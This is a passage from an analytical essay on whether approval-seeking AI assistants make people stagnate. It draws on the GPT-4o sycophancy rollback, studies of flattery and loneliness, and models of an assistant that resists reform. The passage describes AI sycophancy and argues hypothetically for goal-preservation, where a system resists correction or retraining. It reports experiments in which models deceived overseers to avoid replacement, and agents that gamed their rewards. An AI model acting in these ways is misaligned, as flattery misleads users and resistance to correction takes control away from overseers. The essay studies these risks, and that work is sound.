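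Judging an influence by how it works may be more promising than judging it only by the preferences it produces. Khader recommends that an aid worker who suspects adaptation discuss it with the people concerned and work out with them what to do. The town's assistant could do something similar by explaining what the college would offer and what two years of building works would be like, and asking residents what they want. This would influence them, but the council could check whether the information was accurate and whether residents were free to disagree. An assistant that maximised the mood score would have no reason to raise the subject, and would have a reason to avoid it if the discussion would leave residents wanting a college they didn't have.

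## What approval-seeking assistants do to people's readiness to change

Like the town's assistant, today's chatbots have an incentive to avoid unwelcome subjects, because companies train them partly on whether users like their answers. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with, flatters or validates its users too readily. Sycophancy matters for stagnation because people often change only after somebody tells them they are wrong.

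### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, for things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

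An invented example shows how a change in weighting alone can do this. Someone tells a chatbot that he plans to quit his job without another lined up. A candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 6 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the candid reply totals 8 − 2w and the flattering one 6 + 3w. Training therefore favours the candid reply when w is below 0.4 and the flattering one when w is above 0.4.

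OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good before release, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

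The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Within days, the company had abandoned a version that scored well on approval, whereas Facebook kept using its metric for most content for years. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model resisted.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This should help with flattery that people tire of or come to regret, but it would do less about flattery they go on enjoying, or about people who have lowered their wants to fit what they have. OpenAI later promised to block a release because of testers' concerns even when the A/B results look good, which is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend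 on users' approval.

### Flattery and apologies

OpenAI described how its model behaved but not how it affected users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both. In response to 3,027 requests for personal advice, 11 models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, although forum users had decided in every case that the poster had. They endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

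Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with a model that either affirmed or criticised their actions. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends by apologising, improving the situation or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much the affirmed group's average ratings differed from the criticised group's.

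| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation. Neither a warmer tone nor the label on the reply changed the effect on people's judgements. The affirming replies may have had this effect because they were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

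People nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the affirming model more, were about 13% more inclined to return to it, and often described it as objective or fair. Choosing replies by user satisfaction would have favoured the ones that left people less willing to change. This is the most direct experimental evidence for the concern that approval-seeking assistants reduce people's readiness to change.

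The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. It is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them reconsider. This may not matter much for stagnation, since a system that maximised approval would avoid criticism anyway. A bigger limitation is that Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after a single exchange and didn't check whether anyone later apologised. The effect on willingness to make amends was also only about a third as large for real conflicts as in the first experiment. Some participants with real conflicts may have been right not to apologise, since no forum had judged their disputes.

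Some evidence from ordinary use points to the same pattern. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes Anthropic's analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Anthropic looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as those in which Claude agrees, without asking any questions, that someone's partner is manipulative. It found severe potential to distort beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, and milder problems in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Users initially rated the affected conversations positively. The figures measure only potential effects, so they don't show how many users ended up with distorted beliefs.

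### Training a model to sound warm

A model can become sycophantic without any training on users' ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate these replies, then tested the models on trivia, medical questions, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

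The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap was 4.9 points for trivia and 8.6 for medicine. It grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief with the question. In one example, a user who felt down said he thought the Earth was flat, and the warm model sympathised and told him he was right.

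To check whether the extra training had caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which did worse on general knowledge. A company that relied on such tests could miss the problem, much as OpenAI did.

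Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not users, so their results don't show that anyone kept a false belief for longer. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone by itself made no difference to how people judged their own conduct. Together, the experiments suggest that friendliness is a problem mainly when training for it also changes what the model tells people. A model could in principle learn to give bad news kindly, as a friend can.

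### Beliefs that come back from the model

Sycophancy affects one person at a time, but a model that learns from many users can also pass their opinions back to all of them. In Qiu and colleagues' formal model of this feedback loop, a group is certain to miss the truth when (N−1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. Their work concerns beliefs and values and doesn't test a wellbeing metric, but it is relevant here because λ₁, the weight the language model gives each user's opinion, represents how strongly the model learns from people's preferences.

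The threshold is at 1 because each trip round the loop multiplies the influence of a piece of evidence by (N−1)λ₁λ₂. The language model passes the evidence to N−1 users, who give it a weight of λ₂, and then learns it back from each of them with a weight of λ₁. If the product is 1.1, evidence from the start counts about 117 times as much after 50 round trips. Each new observation enters with only its ordinary weight, so the group can't correct its early errors. If the product is 0.9, the early evidence keeps only about half a percent of its original influence after 50 trips, and new observations outweigh it.

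Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played an authority, which read all the opinions and sent back a summary. The simulated people then revised their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority. On all four questions, opinions bunched near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9 out of 1. On whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, the average opinion moved from near the middle to around 0.9.

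This shows that the loop can reduce disagreement, but the simulated people could consult only an authority that repeated their own views. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include new evidence. A belief is locked in only if people keep it when new evidence contradicts it, which the simulation didn't test.

For evidence from real users, they analysed 837,989 conversations from a website that gave 167,062 people access to ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted more than five million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts grouped into broader and broader clusters. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. To score diversity, they considered pairs of concepts drawn at random from users' messages and found the smallest cluster that contained both:

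diversity = 1 − log(average of T/S)/log T,

where T is the size of the whole tree and S is the size of that cluster. If the tree has a million concepts and every pair shares a cluster of 1,000, diversity is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. It is 1 when the concepts are all unrelated and 0 when they are all the same.

Over the year, diversity on these topics fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The website switched to a new version of one of the models on three dates in the data, and after each switch the slope of the trend turned downwards on the main measure. Qiu and colleagues describe these changes as sudden drops in diversity, but their method tests for sudden changes in slope. Most other influences on what people write about change gradually, so a sudden change in slope on the day of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it.

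The new version could have had this effect without any feedback loop, for instance by attracting people who wanted help with tasks it did better. Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually to rule out changes in who was using the site. All six of their diversity measures fell after version changes, but only two of the drops were statistically significant, and they say they aren't yet certain what caused them. Someone can also keep asking about the same few moral questions while changing their mind about all of them, so a narrower range of topics is weak evidence of fixed beliefs.

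OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode partly by offering more personalisation. Qiu and colleagues argue that fitting models to individual users would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their formal model, lock-in can occur with any number of people.

### How users say they are doing

A Stanford University study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. El Cronista's *Hablar de los problemas personales con la IA* reports that people with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to use the app for companionship, and that using it this way was associated with lower wellbeing. The link was stronger among people who used the app intensively or shared sensitive information, though heavy use didn't go with low wellbeing for everyone.

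Under 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but more than half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner, according to El Español's *Los 'chatbots' de IA que prometen combatir la soledad pueden acabar agravándola* (2026). Over 80% of the conversations they shared involved emotional or social support. The researchers used language models to analyse 464,687 messages from 237 participants.

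Diyi Yang, one of the survey's researchers, said in a statement quoted in PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) that in many cases people feel lonelier when they engage with AI. The survey can't show that the chatbots caused this, because lonely people may be more likely to seek them out. Yang's colleague Yutong Zhang was more cautious, saying in Jenny.gr's *Οι άνθρωποι που χρησιμοποιούν την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη για συντροφιά* (2026) that AI may not be the cause of people's problems, though it may not be making them happier either. Whatever the cause, a company that treated heavy use as a sign of satisfaction would be wrong about many of these users.

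For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic surveyed a broader group of 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. In March, about 70% said their lives were going well or very well, roughly the same as in surveys of the general public. Time spent with Claude had almost no relationship with wellbeing. People who used AI deliberately and felt in control of it tended to report better lives, while those who felt resigned to it reported worse ones (Anews, *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds*, 2026).

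Over the six months, life satisfaction stayed about the same, but people's confidence in their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 points among those aged 18 to 24. The largest fall was on a statement about gaining new skills and knowledge, according to HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες*. The researchers took this to mean that people felt they were learning more slowly, not that they had lost knowledge. Someone who tracked only life satisfaction would have missed the fall in confidence. These results are roughly what one would expect from a population that was contented but had begun to stagnate.

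There are good reasons not to attribute the fall in how capable people felt to Claude yet. Anthropic found that changes in Claude use didn't explain the fall, and people who increased their use felt slightly more capable, if anything. September is also when many young people start a course or a job, which may make them feel less capable for a while. Diario TI's *Anthropic* lists further limitations. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, the company wrote its own questions instead of using validated ones, and only 28% of participants completed the second survey. People who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out.

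Two other findings bear on adaptive preferences. A quarter of the youngest group said that one of their skills had got worse since they started using AI, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. Yet people who reported such a loss didn't rate their capabilities any lower. The researchers suggest that many now include what they can do with AI's help when they rate themselves. That may be reasonable, but it could also hide a decline in what they can do alone. By contrast, people who felt resigned to AI were less satisfied than others, which suggests that they hadn't fully adapted their wants to it. One participant said he missed writing code but that there was no going back.

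In an experiment reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI. Some said they had asked people for help with things they would normally have given to AI.

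This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's finding that time spent with Claude was unrelated to wellbeing. The two studies covered different products and outcomes, and a correlation can hide an effect if people who are already doing well use AI more. The experiment also isn't evidence about flattery, since 84.4% of participants used AI most often for productivity. It is relevant to stagnation because these people could have been less lonely all along, but their loneliness fell only when researchers asked them to stop using AI. They may have lost something by stopping, such as getting their work done faster.

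### Weeks, months and years

Julian De Freitas, who studies people's relationships with AI at Harvard Business School, has found that talking to a caring chatbot makes people feel less lonely. In the Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, he says the relief follows each conversation for at least a week, but people don't start the next day any less lonely than they started the first. He thinks the relief is worth celebrating, particularly because the loneliest people benefit most. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, thinks such chatbots sound like an addictive technology.

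A chatbot judged by the relief it provides could score well even if the user's usual loneliness never improves. Suppose a woman's loneliness is 6 out of 10 every evening and a chat brings it down to 4. The chatbot would earn 2 points a night for as long as she kept using it. If she joined a choir and her usual loneliness fell to 3, a chat might bring it down only to 2, and the chatbot would earn half as much. The metric would therefore favour a chatbot that didn't mention the choir. De Freitas wants apps to encourage people to go out and talk to others instead.

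*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a three-week trial in which Ibrahim and others assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots. People given the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with their in-person social contact and more likely to go back to the chatbot. This suggests that the preference Cheng and colleagues found after one conversation can last for weeks, and that flattery may make ordinary company seem worse by comparison.

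In an article for an app company, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, Moen (2026) describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. People who used social chatbots more tended to become lonelier, and lonelier people tended to use them more. If both effects are real, they could keep someone lonely and using chatbots for a long time. However, the study was not an experiment, and some other change in people's lives, such as a divorce, could have increased both loneliness and chatbot use.

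None of these studies measured whether people with agreeable assistants became less likely to retrain, leave a bad job or change their minds over several years. A direct test would randomly assign people an assistant trained either for approval or for candour, then record what they learned and changed as well as how satisfied they were. It would be hard to run for long enough, because companies keep replacing their models. In Anthropic's study, the share of women's conversations that contained flattering replies fell from 8% in the spring to 1% by September, and men's fell from 2.6% to 0.5%. A trial that began in the spring with the ordinary version of Claude would have been testing a less flattering assistant by the autumn.

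## Why such a system would resist disturbance and correction

There is no evidence that OpenAI's flattering model resisted being withdrawn, but a system that plans further ahead could have reasons to resist. The simplest reason comes from the rating scale.

### A score with little room to rise

Suppose the town's mood score has reached 9.5. The council proposes a reform that has a 60% chance of raising it to 10 and a 40% chance of lowering it to 8.5, permanently in either case. The expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8.5, or 9.4. That is 0.1 below the present score, so the assistant advises against the reform.

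The size of the real improvement makes no difference, because residents could only answer 10 even if success gave them days that deserved a 12. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect, meaning that a measure stops registering differences near its upper limit. On a scale with no upper limit, the expected change would be 0.6 × 2.5 − 0.4 × 1, a gain of 1.1.

If a successful reform always raises the score from its present value s to 10, and a failed one lowers it by d, attempting a reform raises the expected score only when the chance of success is above d/(d + 10 − s). The table uses d = 1.

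| Present score | Gain from success | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 17% |
| 8 | 2 | 33% |
| 9 | 1 | 50% |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 10 | 0 | No chance is high enough |

The assistant therefore becomes more cautious as the score improves, although nobody told it to be cautious. Weighting losses more heavily than gains would raise these thresholds further. If the council decides to go ahead at 9.5 anyway, the assistant can expect to gain 0.1 points a day by stopping it.

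An average can hide a ceiling even when nothing is uncertain. Say 60 of 100 residents already answer 10, and a reform makes life two points better for them and one point worse for the other 40. The real average rises by 0.8, but the score falls by 0.4, because only the losses show up. (A council might still reject this reform as unfair, but the score would be a bad reason for doing so.)

This argument depends heavily on the reform being permanent. If the council could undo a failure after one year, the expected gain over ten years would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3 and the expected loss would be 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.4, so the assistant would support the reform. Likewise, the assistant that planned one resident's evenings kept experimenting even at 9.9 because a bad evening lasted only a day. A ceiling mainly gives a system reason to oppose changes that are hard to reverse.

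### Holding a score steady

A designer worried about mood swings might tell the assistant to keep the score at 8 instead of raising it. The usual way to do this is to penalise the squared distance from a set point, here (x − 8)². A day at 7 or 9 adds a penalty of 1, and a day at 10 adds a penalty of 4. If good news lifted the whole town to 10, the assistant would reduce its penalty by cancelling concerts until the mood came back down, because the penalty depends only on the score and not on whether anyone wanted it to change.

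Squaring also makes uncertainty costly, because

average penalty = (average score − 8)² + variance of the score.

A reform that is equally likely to leave the town at 7 or at 9 has an average penalty of 1, even though its expected score is 8. If the town is already at 8, the assistant would oppose the reform simply because its result is hard to predict. A drift of 0.1 has a penalty of only 0.01, so the assistant would tolerate minor changes and work hardest against large ones.

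Few designers would deliberately hold happiness at 8, but a system can also acquire a set point from its own history if it treats whatever has been usual as the state to return to. Researchers have studied such agents for other reasons, at first to address a puzzle about the brain.

### The dark room

In information theory, the surprise of an event is −log₂ p, where p is the probability a model assigns to it. An event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and a 1 in 1,000 event has about 10 bits. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things survive by keeping their surprise low. Critics objected that the best way to do this would be to find a dark, silent room and never leave, which most animals don't do. This objection became known as the dark room problem.

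Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed the dark-room problem in a 2012 paper written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that critics have confused two quantities. A dark room minimises H(s), the average unpredictability of sensations, but he says living things minimise H(s|m), their average surprise given a model, m, shaped by evolution and experience. As an invented example, an animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 1% would receive 6.6 bits of surprise at every moment in the room, and would leave. A cave animal whose model gives it a probability of 99% would receive about 0.01 bits, and would stay. Friston points out that some animals are adapted to caves.

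The theorist Chris Thornton sees a dilemma. The principle seems true by definition if the model can contain any expectation at all, but if the model contains none, the principle predicts that animals will behave very stupidly.

Sun and Firestone made the same point in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They argue that hunger doesn't solve the problem, because someone lying in the dark can predict it perfectly well. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". The remaining answer is that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them. Sun and Firestone think this is either false or empty, since a similar prediction could explain anything anyone does. They compare it to the psychologist B.F. Skinner's claim that people who talk to themselves are rewarding themselves, which Noam Chomsky attacked on the same grounds.

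Defenders gave two answers that year.

- Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that useful predictions are biased towards good outcomes. The body goes on predicting adequate blood sugar during a famine, and the mismatch drives the animal to look for food.
- Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent minimising surprise over a long future has to learn about the world first. The mathematics then includes a term that rewards gaining information, so the agent leaves the room even though this raises its surprise for a while.

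In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine adding a drip and a thermostat to the room so that every bodily prediction comes true, and they doubt that anyone would stay. They also argue that calling a prediction optimistic assumes a desire, though the theory was supposed to do without desires. A further problem is that people try to prevent some of the things they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask her friends to stop her, but the theory implies that she should act to make the prediction come true. On the idea of minimising surprise over the long run, they ask how long that is, and how a last adventure would make a terminally ill person better at predicting.

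The criticism of optimism seems right, and at least one later defence of the free-energy principle, *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, also rejects that answer. The dispute is about whether one principle can explain human minds, but the matter is simpler for an artificial agent, because its designers decide what its model contains. Friston's reply relies on expectations that evolution supplied. An agent rewarded only for familiar states has no such expectations, as Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) note in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*.

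### Agents built to avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents of this sort. After each action, the agent's reward is log p, where p is the probability of the new state according to a simple statistical model of the states the agent has seen so far in that episode. When a state consists of continuous measurements, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot, the reward for each measurement s is, apart from a constant,

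−log σ − (s − μ)²/(2σ²),

where μ is the average so far and σ is the standard deviation. This is the squared penalty again, with the running average as its set point.

Applied to the town's mood score, the formula would make a long calm period harder to disturb. The penalty for a one-point departure is 0.5 when σ is 1, but 50 when σ is 0.1. The set point moves slowly. After 100 days averaging 8, ten days at 9 would raise the average only to 8.09. An assistant with this reward would eventually get used to a new level of happiness, as people do, but it would have the most reason to oppose the change when the town had been steady for longest.

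Berseth and colleagues tested their agents mainly in unstable environments, where disorder builds up unless someone acts. After 3,000 rounds of training on a small Tetris board, an agent that nobody had told to clear rows played without losing, matching one trained on the game's own reward. Others dodged fireballs in a version of the shooting game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents rewarded for novelty instead piled up increasingly varied patterns of blocks in Tetris, or jumped off the cliff.

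The researchers also estimated the entropy of the states each agent visited, which is higher when the states are more varied. The table shows the difference from an agent that acted at random.

| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | Surprise-minimising agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 |
| Doom, dodging fireballs | −1.2 | −7.3 |
| Doom, defending a line | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Berzerk, an Atari game | +17.2 | −2.9 |

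In the first three games, things happened without the agent's help, so seeking novelty added little variety and avoiding surprise removed a lot. Berzerk showed the reverse pattern.

Some agents avoided surprise in ways the researchers didn't want. In the Doom games, they learned to end the episode as soon as possible because each new one returned them to a familiar starting position, so the researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, an agent could keep variety low by quickly stacking its pieces in one tower and losing, so the researchers made the episode continue after a loss.

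A surprise-minimising agent doesn't always oppose upheaval, however. In a maze with pursuing enemies, one such agent learned to search for doors whose positions kept changing. This raised its surprise at first, but let it reach a safe room where little happened. It learned to do this only after the researchers added a bonus for exploring. A surprise-minimising assistant might likewise accept two years of building works if it expected the town to be more predictable afterwards.

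Agents rewarded for minimising surprise achieved very little in quiet environments. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a surprise-minimising agent that learned to stand still in a maze where nothing else moved. The agent also scored zero on the Atari game Freeway. Furutanpey and Dustdar repeated the maze test 15 times on a 10-by-10 grid. At its best, the surprise minimiser reached the exit in about 1% of episodes, while two novelty-seeking methods reached it every time. Late in training, every method without a task reward largely stopped reaching the exit, perhaps because there was nothing left to learn in the maze.

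In another of Hugessen and colleagues' environments, the surprise minimiser caught randomly moving butterflies because every free butterfly kept changing the scene. This is a simple case of an agent removing a source of disturbance, and a town has many such sources, including residents who like trying new things. The effect was weaker in Furutanpey and Dustdar's tests, where the surprise minimiser caught 2.71 butterflies per episode, compared with 2.29 for a random walker and 3.26 for one of the novelty seekers.

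None of these agents had a wellbeing score, and the games are tiny compared with a town. But the experiments show that an agent can learn to suppress change without being instructed to preserve a particular state. Berseth and colleagues see a possible benefit, because a penalty for surprise might discourage strange behaviour that exploits a badly specified reward.

### Guarding the objective

So far the system has been protecting a state of the town, but it could also protect the objective by which it judges that state. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument well known. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses the word "drives" for tendencies that will appear in advanced AI systems unless designers counteract them, and one of these is the tendency to keep the present objective. The argument depends on four premises.

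1. The system chooses actions by predicting their results and scoring them with its present objective.
2. It can predict that changing the objective would change what it does later.
3. Those later actions would score worse on the present objective.
4. It can do something to prevent the change, at a cost lower than the loss it expects.

Suppose the council plans to replace the mood score with a measure of residents' skills. The assistant predicts that over the next ten years the average mood will be 8.1 if it keeps its objective and 7.9 if it doesn't. Changing the objective therefore lowers the total mood score by 0.2 points a day for 3,650 days, or 730 points. The new measure is better for residents, but the assistant doesn't count this because it still compares the two objectives by mood score.

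Whether the assistant would act on this depends on its chance of success. If it tried to block the change and failed, the council might switch it off, and mood might then average 2 points lower, a loss of 7,300. Blocking is worthwhile only if the chance of failure times 7,300 is less than 730, so the assistant needs a better than 90% chance of success. A stronger system might therefore resist correction even if a weaker one with the same objective accepted every correction, which makes good behaviour in early tests less reassuring.

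Omohundro allows some exceptions. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk given the year before, lists three:

- the objective might refer to its own stored form, so that the system scores best by rewriting it;
- storing the objective might take up so much memory that the system deletes parts it doesn't expect to use;
- the system might add a wish for revenge and reveal it to rivals, to deter them from attacking.

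He considers the first two unlikely in practice. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds a more useful case, in which a criminal system agrees, to avoid being locked up, to add obeying the law to its objective. By the same reasoning, the town's assistant should accept a revised objective if the alternative is being switched off.

The first premise is the easiest to doubt. Omohundro supports it with a theorem from economics, which he takes to show that an agent must act as if it maximises some expected utility, or others can exploit it. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste money travelling in circles. He argues that a self-improving system would try to remove such faults and so end up with a clear objective worth protecting. But consistency doesn't determine the objective. A system that always lets the council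 correct it can be consistent if being open to correction is one of the things it values. The theorem supports the conclusion only for systems whose objective leaves out openness to correction, as the mood score does.

Today's language models don't contain a written objective. Training rewards certain behaviour, but the resulting network may have a different goal, or none. A system that planned only one day ahead would have no reason to protect next year's objective, even if it maximised the mood score each day.

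Whether a system resists a new measure also depends on what its objective refers to. An assistant whose only objective was a high score might favour a new measure if it were easier to score well on, but one whose objective was residents' actual moods would have a reason to resist the change. Hibbard's remedy for the delusion box is to give the system an objective that refers to the world itself, which could make it more protective of that objective.

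Experiments from 2025 and 2026 partly support Omohundro's argument. In some tests, language models that learned they were about to be retrained or replaced took steps to prevent it, including deceiving the people in charge. The behaviour varied widely between models and often depended on how researchers worded the scenario. Many scenarios also left the model few other ways to pursue its goal. It is hard to tell whether a model was protecting a goal, trying to finish its task or imitating stories about AI. The results show that trained models can act to preserve their goals, but not that all capable models will. Most of the experiments involved goals other than a wellbeing score, so applying the results to the town's assistant is an inference.

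### When people defend the score

People can defend a measure without the system's help, as Facebook's managers did. In the town, the mayor may have campaigned on the score of 8.1, and the assistant's supplier may have a contract that pays by the point. Statisticians might have a better reason to object, since a new question would make it impossible to compare this year with earlier ones.

One way to distinguish the two kinds of resistance is to ask who would still object if the council switched the assistant off for a month. If the mayor would, redesigning the assistant to accept correction won't solve the problem. The council would need to change the contract or stop judging the mayor by the score. Both cases differ from an AI built specifically to preserve the present order.

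The two could reinforce each other. Every year of free concerts adds musicians and organisers who would lose work if the council changed course. An assistant that planned far enough ahead could learn to favour programmes with loyal supporters, because those programmes are harder to cancel. The council would then hear objections only from residents and might never suspect the assistant.

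## Whether a happy but unchanging world would be a bad outcome

An assistant that defends a town's happiness against change does harm only if the town could be better. That is easy to believe of the town in the example, because its mood score was flawed and it had no college. A harder case is a world where everyone really is very happy, the happiness is secure, and nothing important ever changes again.

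### If pleasure is the only good

A hedonist can question whether such a world lacks anything. If pleasure is the only thing that is good for people in itself, and everyone already feels as much of it as they can, then no reform could make anyone better off, and keeping the world as it is would not be a failure.

*A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble 2016) argues that something can benefit or harm a person only if it affects what her experiences are like. If things could benefit or harm her without doing so, Bramble says, they could also do it after her death. Vincent van Gogh died knowing that almost nobody appreciated his paintings, and his enormous posthumous fame hasn't made his life any less unfortunate. Bramble accepts that this argument isn't decisive, since later fame might improve a life very slightly. But if he is right, a discovery that nobody makes can harm people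 only by leaving them with worse experiences than they would otherwise have had, which can't happen in a world where happiness is already at its maximum.

Reaching the maximum would probably mean changing people as well as their surroundings. John Stuart Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about, and realised that he wouldn't. The philosopher David Pearce thinks Mill was right. In Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, he suggests using drugs or gene therapy to raise the level of happiness people return to on the hedonic treadmill. A hedonist has no objection as long as the extra pleasure is real, even though the change looks a little like making people easier to satisfy.

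Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, also asks readers not to dismiss safe and permanent bliss out of hand. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of his *Deep Utopia* treats this bliss as the worst case in a world where people can have whatever they like, because anyone who runs out of things to do can still choose it.

### Editing out boredom

People might get bored in an unchanging world. *Utopic Nightmares*, an online essay, argues that boredom is a feeling like any other, and that a society with enough control over minds could remove it. According to the essay, this would make sense once the benefits of further progress no longer made up for the pleasure people lose to boredom.

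The essay concludes from this reasoning that if there is a best set of genes and a best upbringing, fairness seems to require giving them to everyone, which would make everyone the same. The essayist admits to being somewhat horrified by the idea, but adds that intelligent people from the past would be horrified by the present. Commenters replied that people may enjoy having friends who aren't copies of themselves, and that one disease could wipe out an identical population. A hedonist can accept both points, because both concern how much pleasure there will be.

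Another critic of the essay answered with a toy model. An agent estimates N, the number of future states it can still reach, and tries to increase it. Its pleasure at each step is the change in N plus a constant, c. When N stops growing, its pleasure is c, so being stuck feels bad if c is −1, and the agent enjoys being stuck for ever if c is +1. Changing c from −1 to +1 makes every stuck moment feel 2 points better but does not change N. The critic concluded that removing boredom would improve how people feel without improving how well they are doing.

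This assumes that wellbeing depends on how many futures remain open, which hedonists deny. The model is more convincing as an account of why boredom is useful, since dissatisfaction also helped the agents in the grid experiments to explore. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the way to recognise a local optimum is to move far enough away from it. People who no longer got bored would have less reason to move, so they might never learn that they had stopped short of the maximum. The essayist agreed that nobody should remove boredom before understanding the consequences.

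### The experience machine

Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that gives people any experiences they like for life. He used it to test whether anything matters besides how life feels from the inside. In his 1989 version, you forget once inside that you chose to enter, and friendly aliens provide machines for everyone, so nobody needs you to stay outside. If only experiences matter, you should enter, but Nozick expected most people to refuse.

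Many philosophers have treated people's refusal to enter the experience machine as a decisive refutation of hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that the refusal can't be a strict proof, because people can value something that isn't valuable in itself. The argument works better as an inference that most people prefer reality because reality matters. Later experiments suggested other explanations for that preference.

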